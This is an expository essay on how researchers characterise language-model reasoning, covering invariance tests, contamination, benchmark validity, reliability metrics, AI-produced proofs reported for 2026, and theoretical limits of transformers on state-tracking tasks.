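# How Language Models Reason: Mapping What Their Reasoning Depends On, Where It Stops Working and How It Fails

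## What it means to characterise a model's reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far; the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers set the model's numerical parameters by training it on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. These models write software, answer legal questions and solve mathematical problems, and people often call this reasoning. Researchers who study it try to find out what a model's answers depend on, where the model stops getting them right, and what its errors have in common.

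When a problem takes several steps, a language model can answer straight away or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. These steps affect the answer because each new token depends on the text before it, including the model's own. At first, users obtained a chain of thought by asking for one in the prompt. Developers now also train models to write one, as with OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, which are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more probable. For a mathematics problem, the reward may be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a chain of thought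 with a mistake in the middle still earns the full reward if the final answer is correct.

The resulting abilities are uneven. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) remark that such systems may solve very hard college-level mathematics yet struggle with some basic arithmetic. We therefore can't assume that a language model that solves hard problems can also solve easier ones, as a teacher safely could with a student, so we have to find out what the model's successes and failures depend on.

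### Right answers and the process behind them

Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define reasoning as the process of drawing conclusions from available information, usually a set of premises. They chose this definition for its breadth. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) criticises it, reviewing existing definitions and finding the meaning of the word thoroughly unclear. Several of those definitions refer to "thinking" or a "cognitive process", which assumes what is in dispute. Mondorf and Plank's definition assumes less, but it is broad enough to include a pocket calculator. Saying that a language model reasons therefore tells us very little unless we also explain how it reaches its conclusions.

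Mondorf and Plank distinguish reasoning performance, which concerns outcomes and is usually measured by accuracy, from reasoning behaviour, which concerns how the system arrives at them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the notation T, A = M(x, C), where the model M receives a prompt x and a context C, and returns a text of intermediate steps T and an answer A. A correct answer doesn't show what process produced it, since the model may have worked the problem out or may have seen it, with its answer, during training. Reading T isn't enough to identify the process either, because T is more text from the same model. The degree to which T reflects what determined the answer, called its faithfulness, needs separate evidence. Psychologists have a similar difficulty with people, whose reasoning is mostly hidden, and ask them to think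 aloud.

### Dependence, invariance and sensitivity

An easier way to study the process is to change something and see how the answer changes. An answer functionally depends on a feature if changing that feature, with everything else held fixed, changes the answer or its probability. Formally, let P(a | z, w) be the probability that the model gives answer a when the feature has value z and everything else, including the model's settings, is w. The answer depends on the feature if P(a | z, w) ≠ P(a | z′, w) for some a, some w and some values z and z′. Almost every word in a prompt meets this definition because it has at least a small effect, so in practice the size of the effect matters more than whether there is one.

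Some dependence is exactly what a problem calls for. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, take arithmetic word problems apart into the numbers, the operations that the text calls for, and surface wording that has no bearing on the result. Here is one of their examples, reworded and with an idle remark added:

> *Mark* has **12** trees in his garden, *three of them taller than his house*. He **plants 13 more**. How many trees does he have now?

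We call the relevant part of the input r (the bold text and the question) and the irrelevant part s (the italics). The right answer depends only on r, so we write it as g(r) = 25.

| Change to the problem | Part changed | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Mark" becomes "Omar" | s | stays 25 |
| The remark about the house disappears | s | stays 25 |
| 13 becomes 14 | r | becomes 26 |
| The question becomes how many more trees he planted than he had before | r | becomes 1 |
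| 12 and 13 become 11 and 14 | r | stays 25 |

A model's answer to a problem can be written as f(r, s), where r is the relevant content, s is the irrelevant content, and g(r) is the correct answer. Sound reasoning gives f(r, s) = g(r) for every s, which requires both invariance and sensitivity. Invariance means that changing only the irrelevant content leaves the answer the same, so f(r, s) = f(r, s′). Sensitivity means that when r becomes r′ and the correct answer changes, the model's answer changes from g(r) to g(r′). It is easy to achieve either property without the other. A program that always answers "25" is perfectly invariant, and one that gives a different answer to every new wording always responds to a change. Among real models from 2019 to 2022 without instruction training, Stolfo and colleagues found that larger ones tended to be more sensitive to changes in the correct result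 but not necessarily more robust to changes that should make no difference.

In the last row of the table, the numbers change but their total stays the same, even though the numbers are relevant to the problem. A model that solves 12 + 13 but fails on 11 + 14 may owe its success to familiarity with particular numbers, and Stolfo and colleagues use this kind of change to isolate that effect. They measure effects in two ways. The first records whether the model's most probable answer changes. The second averages the relative fall in the probability of the old correct answer and the relative rise in the probability of the new one. The second measure can detect smaller effects. If renaming Mark lowers the probability of "25" from 0.9 to 0.6, the top answer is still 25, but the name has had an effect. Their models gave a number directly, so they could read off the probabilities. A reasoning model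 gives its answer at the end of a long and partly random text, so an experimenter generally has to run the same problem many times and count how often each answer appears.

Holding the rest fixed is also hard. Stolfo and colleagues could not swap addition for subtraction without also changing the surrounding words. They had to compare the effect of changing the whole text with the effect of changing it while keeping the operation the same, and infer the operation's influence from the difference.

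The analyst must also decide what belongs in s. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state invariance for any predictor as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where z is a property that ought not to matter and X(z) is the input as it would have been if z had taken a given value. They leave the choice of z to the analyst, case by case. The choice is uncontroversial for Mark's trees, but in law it can take expertise. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) applies the same pair of conditions to law: a verdict should survive changes to immaterial facts and respond to changes to material ones. Its score for the second condition counts any change of verdict, which is a weaker test than its own formal condition that the new verdict be correct. With more than two possible verdicts, a model could change its verdict every time and still be wrong.

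Small choices about what to count affect what a reported number means. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of school-level word problems in which the second version has new names or writes "$5" as "5 dollars". It counts a "flip" when the model gets the original right and the variant wrong. It does not count pairs where the model gets the original wrong and the variant right, although these violate invariance just as much.

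### Limits, failure modes, shortcuts and contamination

We can learn little about a model from a single wrong answer. A failure mode is a recurring kind of error with a stated trigger, such as adding in a number that the question does not need. A limit is a boundary, stated in terms of task features, beyond which a given model under given settings stops succeeding reliably. For example, a model might not reliably add numbers above a certain length without tools and within a fixed number of tokens.

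*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure: fundamental failures, which are usually intrinsic to the architecture and visible across many tasks; limitations in particular fields of application; and robustness issues, where performance looks adequate but shifts under minor variations. Robustness issues correspond closely to a lack of invariance. Calling a failure "fundamental" is a stronger claim because it implies a cause, which a pattern of errors alone does not reveal. Such patterns can also change quickly, so a reported limit is hard to use without a model and a date. According to the survey, GPT-3 largely failed standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, while later models such as o1-mini solve many of them, though small changes to the tests still upset the results.

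Successes need the same care, because a model can reach the right answer through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer on the test items but is not what makes it right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Distinguishing these rules from a rule about shape requires pictures on which the rules give different answers, which no number of pictures of the original kind could provide.

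Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) look for "semantic duplicates", training items worded differently from a test item, where learning to solve the one is enough to solve the other. In a sample of the training data of Olmo 3, a model with public data, they found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming-contest site CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The MBPP figure partly reflects how ordinary its exercises are (one asks for a function that flattens a nested list), and for exercises like these there is no sharp line between contamination and having learned to program.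 When they trained models on such duplicates, scores rose on other questions from the same benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) but mostly did not rise on related benchmarks. So a higher score, even on questions the model has never seen, can reflect a skill narrower than the benchmark's name suggests.

### Three ways to state a capability

The claim that a model "can do addition" has more than one meaning. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) observe in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that researchers usually settle such claims informally, with one group reporting a success and another explaining it away. They set out three conceptions of capability that could make the claims exact.

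The domain conception describes a capability as f|_A ≈ g, meaning that the model f approximately agrees with a target function g over a stated set of inputs A. For addition, g is the sum and A might be pairs of whole numbers below a million. The evidence is behavioural. An investigator tests a sample from A and then needs an argument that extends the result to the untested inputs, such as a theorem about how far results on a sample generalise, or a proof that the output cannot change within some region around a tested input. Choosing A takes care because the true boundary may lie where no human would look for it. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by McCoy and others in which GPT-4 counted less accurately when the correct answer was a number that is rare in text, such as 83, than when it was a common one, such as 100. The natural choice of A, lists of up to a hundred items, would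 therefore have been wrong, because accuracy also depended on how common the answer was in text.

On the internal-computation conception, a capability is a function that some part of the network implements. A model can add if it contains a circuit (a subgraph of the network's units and connections) that performs addition, whether or not that circuit is active on a given input. Researchers gather evidence for such a circuit by tracing the model's computation and intervening on it, which remains technically difficult. This conception is useful when the concern is hidden abilities, because safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it. The model would then fail every behavioural test for an ability that further training could restore.

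The latent-factor conception comes from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. It treats a capability as an unobserved variable that explains why some models do better than others across many test items. To find such variables, researchers need scores from a population of models and a statistical technique, such as factor analysis, that extracts the few variables accounting for most of the variation. These variables may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as an ability, and Anwar and colleagues warn that naming them can mislead.

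A statement may be true under one conception of reasoning and false under another, so two papers can appear to contradict each other when they are studying different things. Claims that a model lacks an ability are especially open to error. A run of wrong answers shows only that f did not match g on those inputs under those prompts. Other prompts or a little extra training often bring out behaviour that earlier tests missed, so repeated failure to elicit an ability does not prove that the network lacks it.

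### Prediction as the standard

All three conceptions cover untested cases, so a good description of a model's reasoning should predict its behaviour on new inputs. "It only matches patterns" and "it really understands arithmetic" both fail this standard as they stand, because either is compatible with any result. By contrast, we can test the claim "it goes wrong when the problem contains a number that the solution does not use" on new problems, and it may turn out false.

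Average scores do badly by this standard, even when a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability its makers claim it does. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that this figure can't be used to make an informed estimate of the model's chance of solving a particular AIME problem, even one known to be easy or very hard. They propose ability profiles, which compare what a task demands with what a model can handle. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this weakness of averages with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One gets worse as roads get more winding, so a passenger can plan around its failures and still use it. Another is unfit to use because it fails in no discernible pattern.

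*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) describes the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, whose entrants state the probability that a given AI system will answer each question of an unseen benchmark correctly. The paper's own method is to ask a language model, which can estimate how often a named system will succeed before that system has answered any questions. A forecast may therefore be good partly because the forecaster knows how capable the system is overall, which requires no account of how it reasons. A description of reasoning has to add to that knowledge by identifying, from the features of the problems, which ones the model will get wrong.

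Safety work needs descriptions of this kind because, as Anwar and colleagues argue, risk assessments should rest on what a system can do in general, and tests only show what it did in particular situations. They see danger in both weak and strong reasoning. A model that reasons poorly in unfamiliar situations may act unsafely without anyone intending it, so its operators need to know which situations to keep it out of. If a model is misaligned, meaning that it does not try to do what its developers intend, good reasoning makes it more effective at pursuing unintended goals. For such a model, the serious mistake is to underestimate what it can do by treating a failed test as proof that it lacks an ability.

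## What test scores and celebrated successes show

Most public claims about how well language models reason rest on benchmark scores or reports of remarkable results. Both record what a model got right. There is a good argument against inferring from them how the model works, or assuming that a model that passes an exam can do what people who pass it can do. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the hardest case for this argument because they go so far beyond any exam.

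### Why a list of successes is not a description

The argument has four premises:

1. Many different procedures give the same answers on any finite set of problems.
2. People mostly publish the attempts that succeeded.
3. The model may have met some of the problems, or close copies of them, in training.
4. A right final answer does not reveal how the model reached it.

If these are true, we can't tell from a list of successes what procedure produced them, and without knowing the procedure we can't predict what the model will do on a problem that isn't on the list.

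The first premise is a matter of logic. Suppose a model answers 12 + 13, 21 + 34 and 40 + 52 correctly. It may have added the numbers properly, or it may have added each column without carrying, which gives the same three answers. On 17 + 25, the first procedure gives 42 and the second gives 32. Including that problem in the test rules out the second procedure but not, for example, one that carries correctly only in numbers below a thousand. However many problems we include, some procedure will get all of them right and go wrong on a problem we left out.

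Testing can still show that a model rarely fails on a given set of problems. If we draw n problems at random from a large set and the model solves them all, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of the set, or 0.3% for 1,000 problems. A model with a higher failure rate would solve every sampled problem less than one time in twenty. This bound holds whatever procedure the model uses, but it covers only the average failure rate over that set and does not extend to problems from other sources.

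If researchers publish only a system's successes, readers can't even tell how often it succeeds. A system that solves one problem in a hundred will produce about a hundred solutions if it tries 10,000 problems, and a system that solves half will produce as many if it tries 200. The two lists of solutions could look much the same, although the first system is far less reliable.

We can't dismiss the third premise for well-known tests, because Spiesberger and colleagues found near-copies in training data of every exercise in one programming benchmark. Researchers do, however, have ways of testing for memorised items. The fourth premise applies to any test that checks only the final answer. In the AIME competition, for example, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A solver who extrapolates a pattern from a few small cases can submit the same answer as someone who proved the result, and the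 grader sees only that answer.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first theorem-proving programs in the 1950s, treated correct output as only a first step in explaining a process. Their programs proved theorems, which showed that the procedures in them were enough to produce proofs. To find out whether people used the same procedures, Newell and Simon compared a program's steps with what people said aloud while solving the same problems. With a language model, we want to explain the model's own process rather than a person's, but an explanation still has to account for the steps as well as the answer.

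We trust people's exam results only because long experience has taught examiners which abilities go together in people. We mostly lack that knowledge about language models, so our trust in exams doesn't justify the same trust in a model's test scores.

### Proofs of open problems

In October and November 2026, AI systems proved several of the best-known conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

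The 1991 local smoothing conjecture implies that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so its focusing is much milder at a typical moment than in the worst case. People had proved only the two-dimensional case. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof in every dimension on 26 October. The company's models had found the proof on 18 October and the next day produced a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles two other central problems of analysis, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, both of which follow from the local smoothing conjecture.

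VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is calculated like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. There are fast ways to compute a determinant, but VP ≠ VNP implies that there are none for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, describes the problem as a warm-up for the most famous open question in computer science, whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI later released its own. Both proofs have Lean versions.

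The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, settled it on 20 November (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). The Lean version passed its check in under 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Math*. In early October, an OpenAI model had already ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip where they could lie, in a 199-page proof described in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

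These cases are part of a wider pattern. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and no more than four were resolved in any earlier year. The count is better evidence than a company's list of its own successes because the ranking doesn't depend on which problems the models solved.

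Results like these undermine several of the premises. One success is enough to disprove the claim that language models cannot do research mathematics, even if the reported successes are a selection. A model also can't have copied the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Reaching a right answer by a wrong route is much less of a concern too, because the output is the whole argument and Lean has checked every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem, but that can be a small job. Leech and colleagues point out that the statement for the 199-page proof takes up nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function.

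A new proof can consist largely of existing techniques. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to a large set of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. One of the mathematicians, Roman Sauer, found his favourite technique in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems, which he thought could hardly be further apart, and called the solutions "deeply creative". The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a field that studies the long-run behaviour of moving systems. The 199-page paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

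Much of what mathematicians do is apply known techniques where nobody had thought to use them, so these examples don't count against the models. They do suggest that the models' success might depend on whether suitable techniques already exist in the literature, but two examples can't establish that. To test it, someone would have to compare how often models fail on problems that need a new technique and on equally hard problems that don't.

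Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%, are counterexamples, such as a single number that disproves a conjecture about all numbers of some kind. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of the human results of the past decade. A computer can search for a counterexample without much insight, but these counts suggest that AI systems don't succeed mainly on problems of that sort. A list of successes can therefore rule out some accounts of how models succeed, provided someone has sorted it by a relevant feature.

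### The attempts that failed

The October release is unusual because we know roughly how many problems the model tried. It attempted about 4,000, according to OpenAI's figures in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and OpenAI published results on 372 (9%). OpenAI counts 63% of these as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. By 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

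Solving 6% of a long list of open problems is an extraordinary result, though far below the 45% that OpenAI had reported in an earlier announcement. This rate depends on the choice of problems as much as on the model, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the model got worse.

OpenAI published no results for about 3,600 of the problems. We don't have even that count for most celebrated successes, but to describe the model's reasoning we would also need to know which problems these were and how the attempts went wrong. The failures might cluster in particular fields, among problems whose shortest proofs are very long, or among problems that no existing technique comes close to solving. Each possibility would lead us to expect something different of the next problem, and the 372 successes are compatible with all three.

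What we count as the system also matters. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this is 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. The 199-page proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more computing. A mathematician working with several models proved the Riemann hypothesis. "AI proved it" can describe all three arrangements, but a problem that can't be solved under one may be solvable under another.

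A test with a fixed list of questions records a model's failures along with its successes, so the failures can be studied too. First Proof is a series of research-level questions for evaluating how useful AI is to mathematicians. In its second round, in June 2026, the best model got six or seven of the ten questions right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). With only ten questions, though, a model that could solve just 40% of such questions would still get six or more right about one time in six.

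### What failures leave open

A list of a model's failures describes its reasoning no better than a list of its successes does. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus describes his "intellectual whiplash" at reading first that Apple researchers had found a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models under surprisingly simple conditions, and then that such models had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The two reports conflict only if we take one of them to describe how the models reason in general.

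Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. People who know how to multiply make mistakes when they are tired or can't read the handwriting, so a mistake doesn't show that they never learned. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine's failure on a task, like a person's, reveals a lack of competence only if the test is free of obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

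*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% required answers in a structured format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. A model might solve a problem but score zero on it because the answer was in the wrong format.

Used carelessly, the distinction between competence and performance can excuse any failure as "mere performance". A claim that a model has the competence is useful only if it comes with a prediction that some stated change will remove the failure. For the format problem, Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. If the model then succeeds, the format was the obstacle, but if it still fails, the format no longer excuses the failure.

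### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures help to tell a missing ability from an unreliable one. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If a model has a p = 0.97 chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that four attempts all fail is 0.03^4, less than one in a million, so pass@4 is practically 1. The chance that all four succeed is 0.97^4, or about 0.885, so the model fails at least once in about 11.5% of sets of four attempts.

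| Chance of success on one attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.938 | 0.063 |
| 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0.656 |
| 0.97 | above 0.99999 | 0.885 |
| 0.99 | above 0.99999 | 0.961 |

The right measure depends on whether someone can tell which attempts succeeded. In mathematics with a proof checker, one correct proof among many failed attempts is enough, because the checker picks it out and the failures only use computing time. Pass@k is therefore the natural measure. A program that reads invoices has no such checker, and its owner needs it to be right every time. At p = 0.97, the chance of reading a hundred invoices in a row correctly is below 5%.

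The formulas assume that the model is equally likely to solve every problem, which is never quite true. Two models can both score 97% on single attempts but differ in how their errors are distributed. If one has a 97% chance of success on each prompt, its pass^4 is 88.5%. If the other always succeeds on 97 of 100 prompts and always fails on the other three, its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 97%. An ordinary benchmark score can't distinguish them, although users could learn to avoid the three prompts the second model fails on and can't avoid the first model's errors in this way.

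Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of reliability on elementary tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November 2026. Its 544 prompts, some with pictures, are grouped in families of four, each made up of a seed prompt and three close variations. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

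The 18 models tested ranged from the strongest available to smaller, faster ones. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. On family pass^4, which requires consistency across the related prompts in a family and across repeated runs, the same five averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer on this measure. The weakest models scored far lower. Across all 18, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

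The top five models scored 100% on family pass@4, so their errors on these tasks seem to come from using an ability inconsistently rather than lacking it. In Firestone's terms, these would be failures of performance, not competence. This finding is more useful than any single funny mistake because it leads us to expect occasional failures on tasks the model usually gets right.

The numbers come from prompts selected for failure, just as famous proofs are selected for success, so they don't estimate how often models err in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media. They kept a new seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, in May and June 2026, and the failure looked absurd to a human reader. This filter also favours inconsistency, since a prompt that a model got right three times out of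 four would pass it. On elementary questions chosen at random, both the error rate and the gap would probably be smaller.

It is also unclear how many of the errors come from reasoning. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs may have misread the picture but reasoned correctly from what it saw.

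### Whether a test measures reasoning

Bean and colleagues define construct validity as how strongly a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the right one. A benchmark can lack validity because its task does not require the phenomenon or because its metric does not capture how well the model did the task.

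For their review they searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, in some cases back to 2018 and in all cases up to 2024, and had 29 experts examine the 445 benchmarks that met their criteria. Reasoning was the stated subject of 18.5% of them. Several findings bear directly on the argument about successes:

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Gives a definition of what it measures | 78.2% |
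| Draws at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Uses exact matching as at least one of its metrics | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence for its own construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions that benchmarks did give, nearly half (47.8%) were of contested concepts. The low figure for random sampling matters because the statistical guarantee described earlier, that a perfect run on n problems bounds the failure rate, holds only if the problems are randomly sampled. Otherwise, a score covers only the items on the test, and extending it to other problems requires further argument. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, whose problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy because contestants may not use calculators. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

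These percentages are approximate. In a sample of 46 papers, each coded by two reviewers, agreement corrected for chance was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, before most tests designed for reasoning models appeared.

Psychologists have disagreed about how to establish a test's validity since 1955, when Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that it depends on a network of expected relations, in which scores correlate with scores on related tests and not with scores on unrelated ones. Denny Borsboom and colleagues objected in 2004 that correlations are irrelevant to validity. They argued that a test is valid if the ability exists and differences in the ability cause differences in the scores.

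Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together as language models get larger and train on more data, so two tests can correlate well without measuring the same ability. Borsboom's condition is stricter than correlation and hard to meet with scores alone. To show that reasoning ability causes the score, we would need to know what in the model produces its answers, which is what we hoped to learn from the score. Experiments that change one feature of a problem at a time can supply part of that evidence.

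A more modest remedy is to improve the metric by grading the whole argument instead of the final answer. Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues did this in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). They gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, too soon for the problems to be in the training data, and had experts mark the written proofs. One model earned about 25% of the points, and all the others earned less than 5%. Reasoning models were doing very well at the time on competitions that check only a number, so exact matching had hidden a large weakness.

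The weakness did not last. That summer, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also marks written proofs, and by autumn 2026 models were proving theorems that no one had been able to prove. The early result was correct for March 2025 models but would badly mislead anyone who applied it to today's models.

Full marks for a proof reflect only the finished argument, which may look nothing like the search that led to it. Mathematicians also leave most of their searching out of their papers. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results with its October release, and Leech and colleagues complain that the company calls them "reasoning traces" although they are compressed accounts of the attempts. For the other 362 results, readers had a paper but no comparable record of how the model arrived at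 the result.

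## Mathematical results on what transformers can compute

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Theorists study which problems this design allows a model to solve, and how many intermediate steps the model would have to write to solve them. Theorems about what transformers cannot do hold for every setting of the network's parameters, or weights, so training cannot overcome these limits.

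### A fixed number of layers

A transformer turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from the positions it has access to, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at the last position in the top layer determines the next token.

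A transformer can process all the positions in a layer at the same time, which makes it fast to train. But each layer needs the output of the one below it, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. A longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers whether its input is ten tokens long or two thousand.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, describes this kind of machine as a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates that turns input bits into an output bit. (This is a mathematical model, different from the circuits that researchers look for inside a trained network.) A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps it needs when gates work in parallel. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same constant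 depth for every input length, if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Multiplication, division and sorting are all in TC0. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0, whose circuits can't compute whether most of their input bits are 1.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit of constant depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, the stacked circuits also have constant depth.

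The theorem assumes that, for an input of n tokens, the network stores each number in at most c log n bits for some constant c, which is about enough to number the positions in the input. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. A fixed number of bits restricts transformers even further, to AC0, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). Some earlier theorems show that transformers are as powerful as any computer, but they assume numbers of unlimited precision.

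### Following five cups

TC0 seems to leave out some problems that look easy. Suppose five cups, marked A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone makes six swaps:

| Swap | Positions exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | A D E B C |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | A D B E C |
| 6 | 1 and 2 | D A B E C |

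Cup A ends up in position 2. Whether swap 4 moves it depends on where the first three swaps have put it. If swap 1 had exchanged positions 1 and 2 instead, cup A would have been in position 4 after swap 3, swap 4 would not have moved it, and it would have ended up in position 3.

Counting the swaps of each kind doesn't help, because their order matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves cup A to position 3, while the same swaps in the opposite order move it to position 2. A light switch is easier to track because whether the light is on depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a TC0 circuit can compute.

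Summarizing the swaps in pairs is quicker than going through them one by one. Swaps 1 and 2 together send whatever is in position 1 to position 5, 3 to 1, and 5 to 3. Swaps 3 and 4 together exchange 1 with 5 and 2 with 4, and swaps 5 and 6 exchange 3 with 4 and 1 with 2. Three people could work out these summaries at the same time. Each summary has to cover all five positions, because nobody knows yet where cup A will be. Applied in order, the three summaries take cup A from 1 to 5, back to 1, and then to 2. Each round of pairing halves the list, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds. The number of rounds grows very slowly as the list gets longer, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

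Nobody has found a method for five cups that needs only a fixed number of rounds, although one exists for four or fewer. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is complete for NC1, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve using gates with two inputs. Every problem in NC1 can therefore be rewritten as a problem about shuffling five cups, so a constant-depth method for the cups would give one for all of NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, in which case no transformer that answers at once can track five cups through swap lists of every length.

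Less artificial tasks have the same structure. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that a model that could follow any sequence of chess moves, written as pairs of squares, could also solve the five-cup problem. They make similar arguments for running computer code and for remembering who holds what in a story. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves the same result for tracking five or more objects in a video. When Merrill and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of permutations, transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn the task, but a single-layer recurrent network, which updates a stored state after every token, did.

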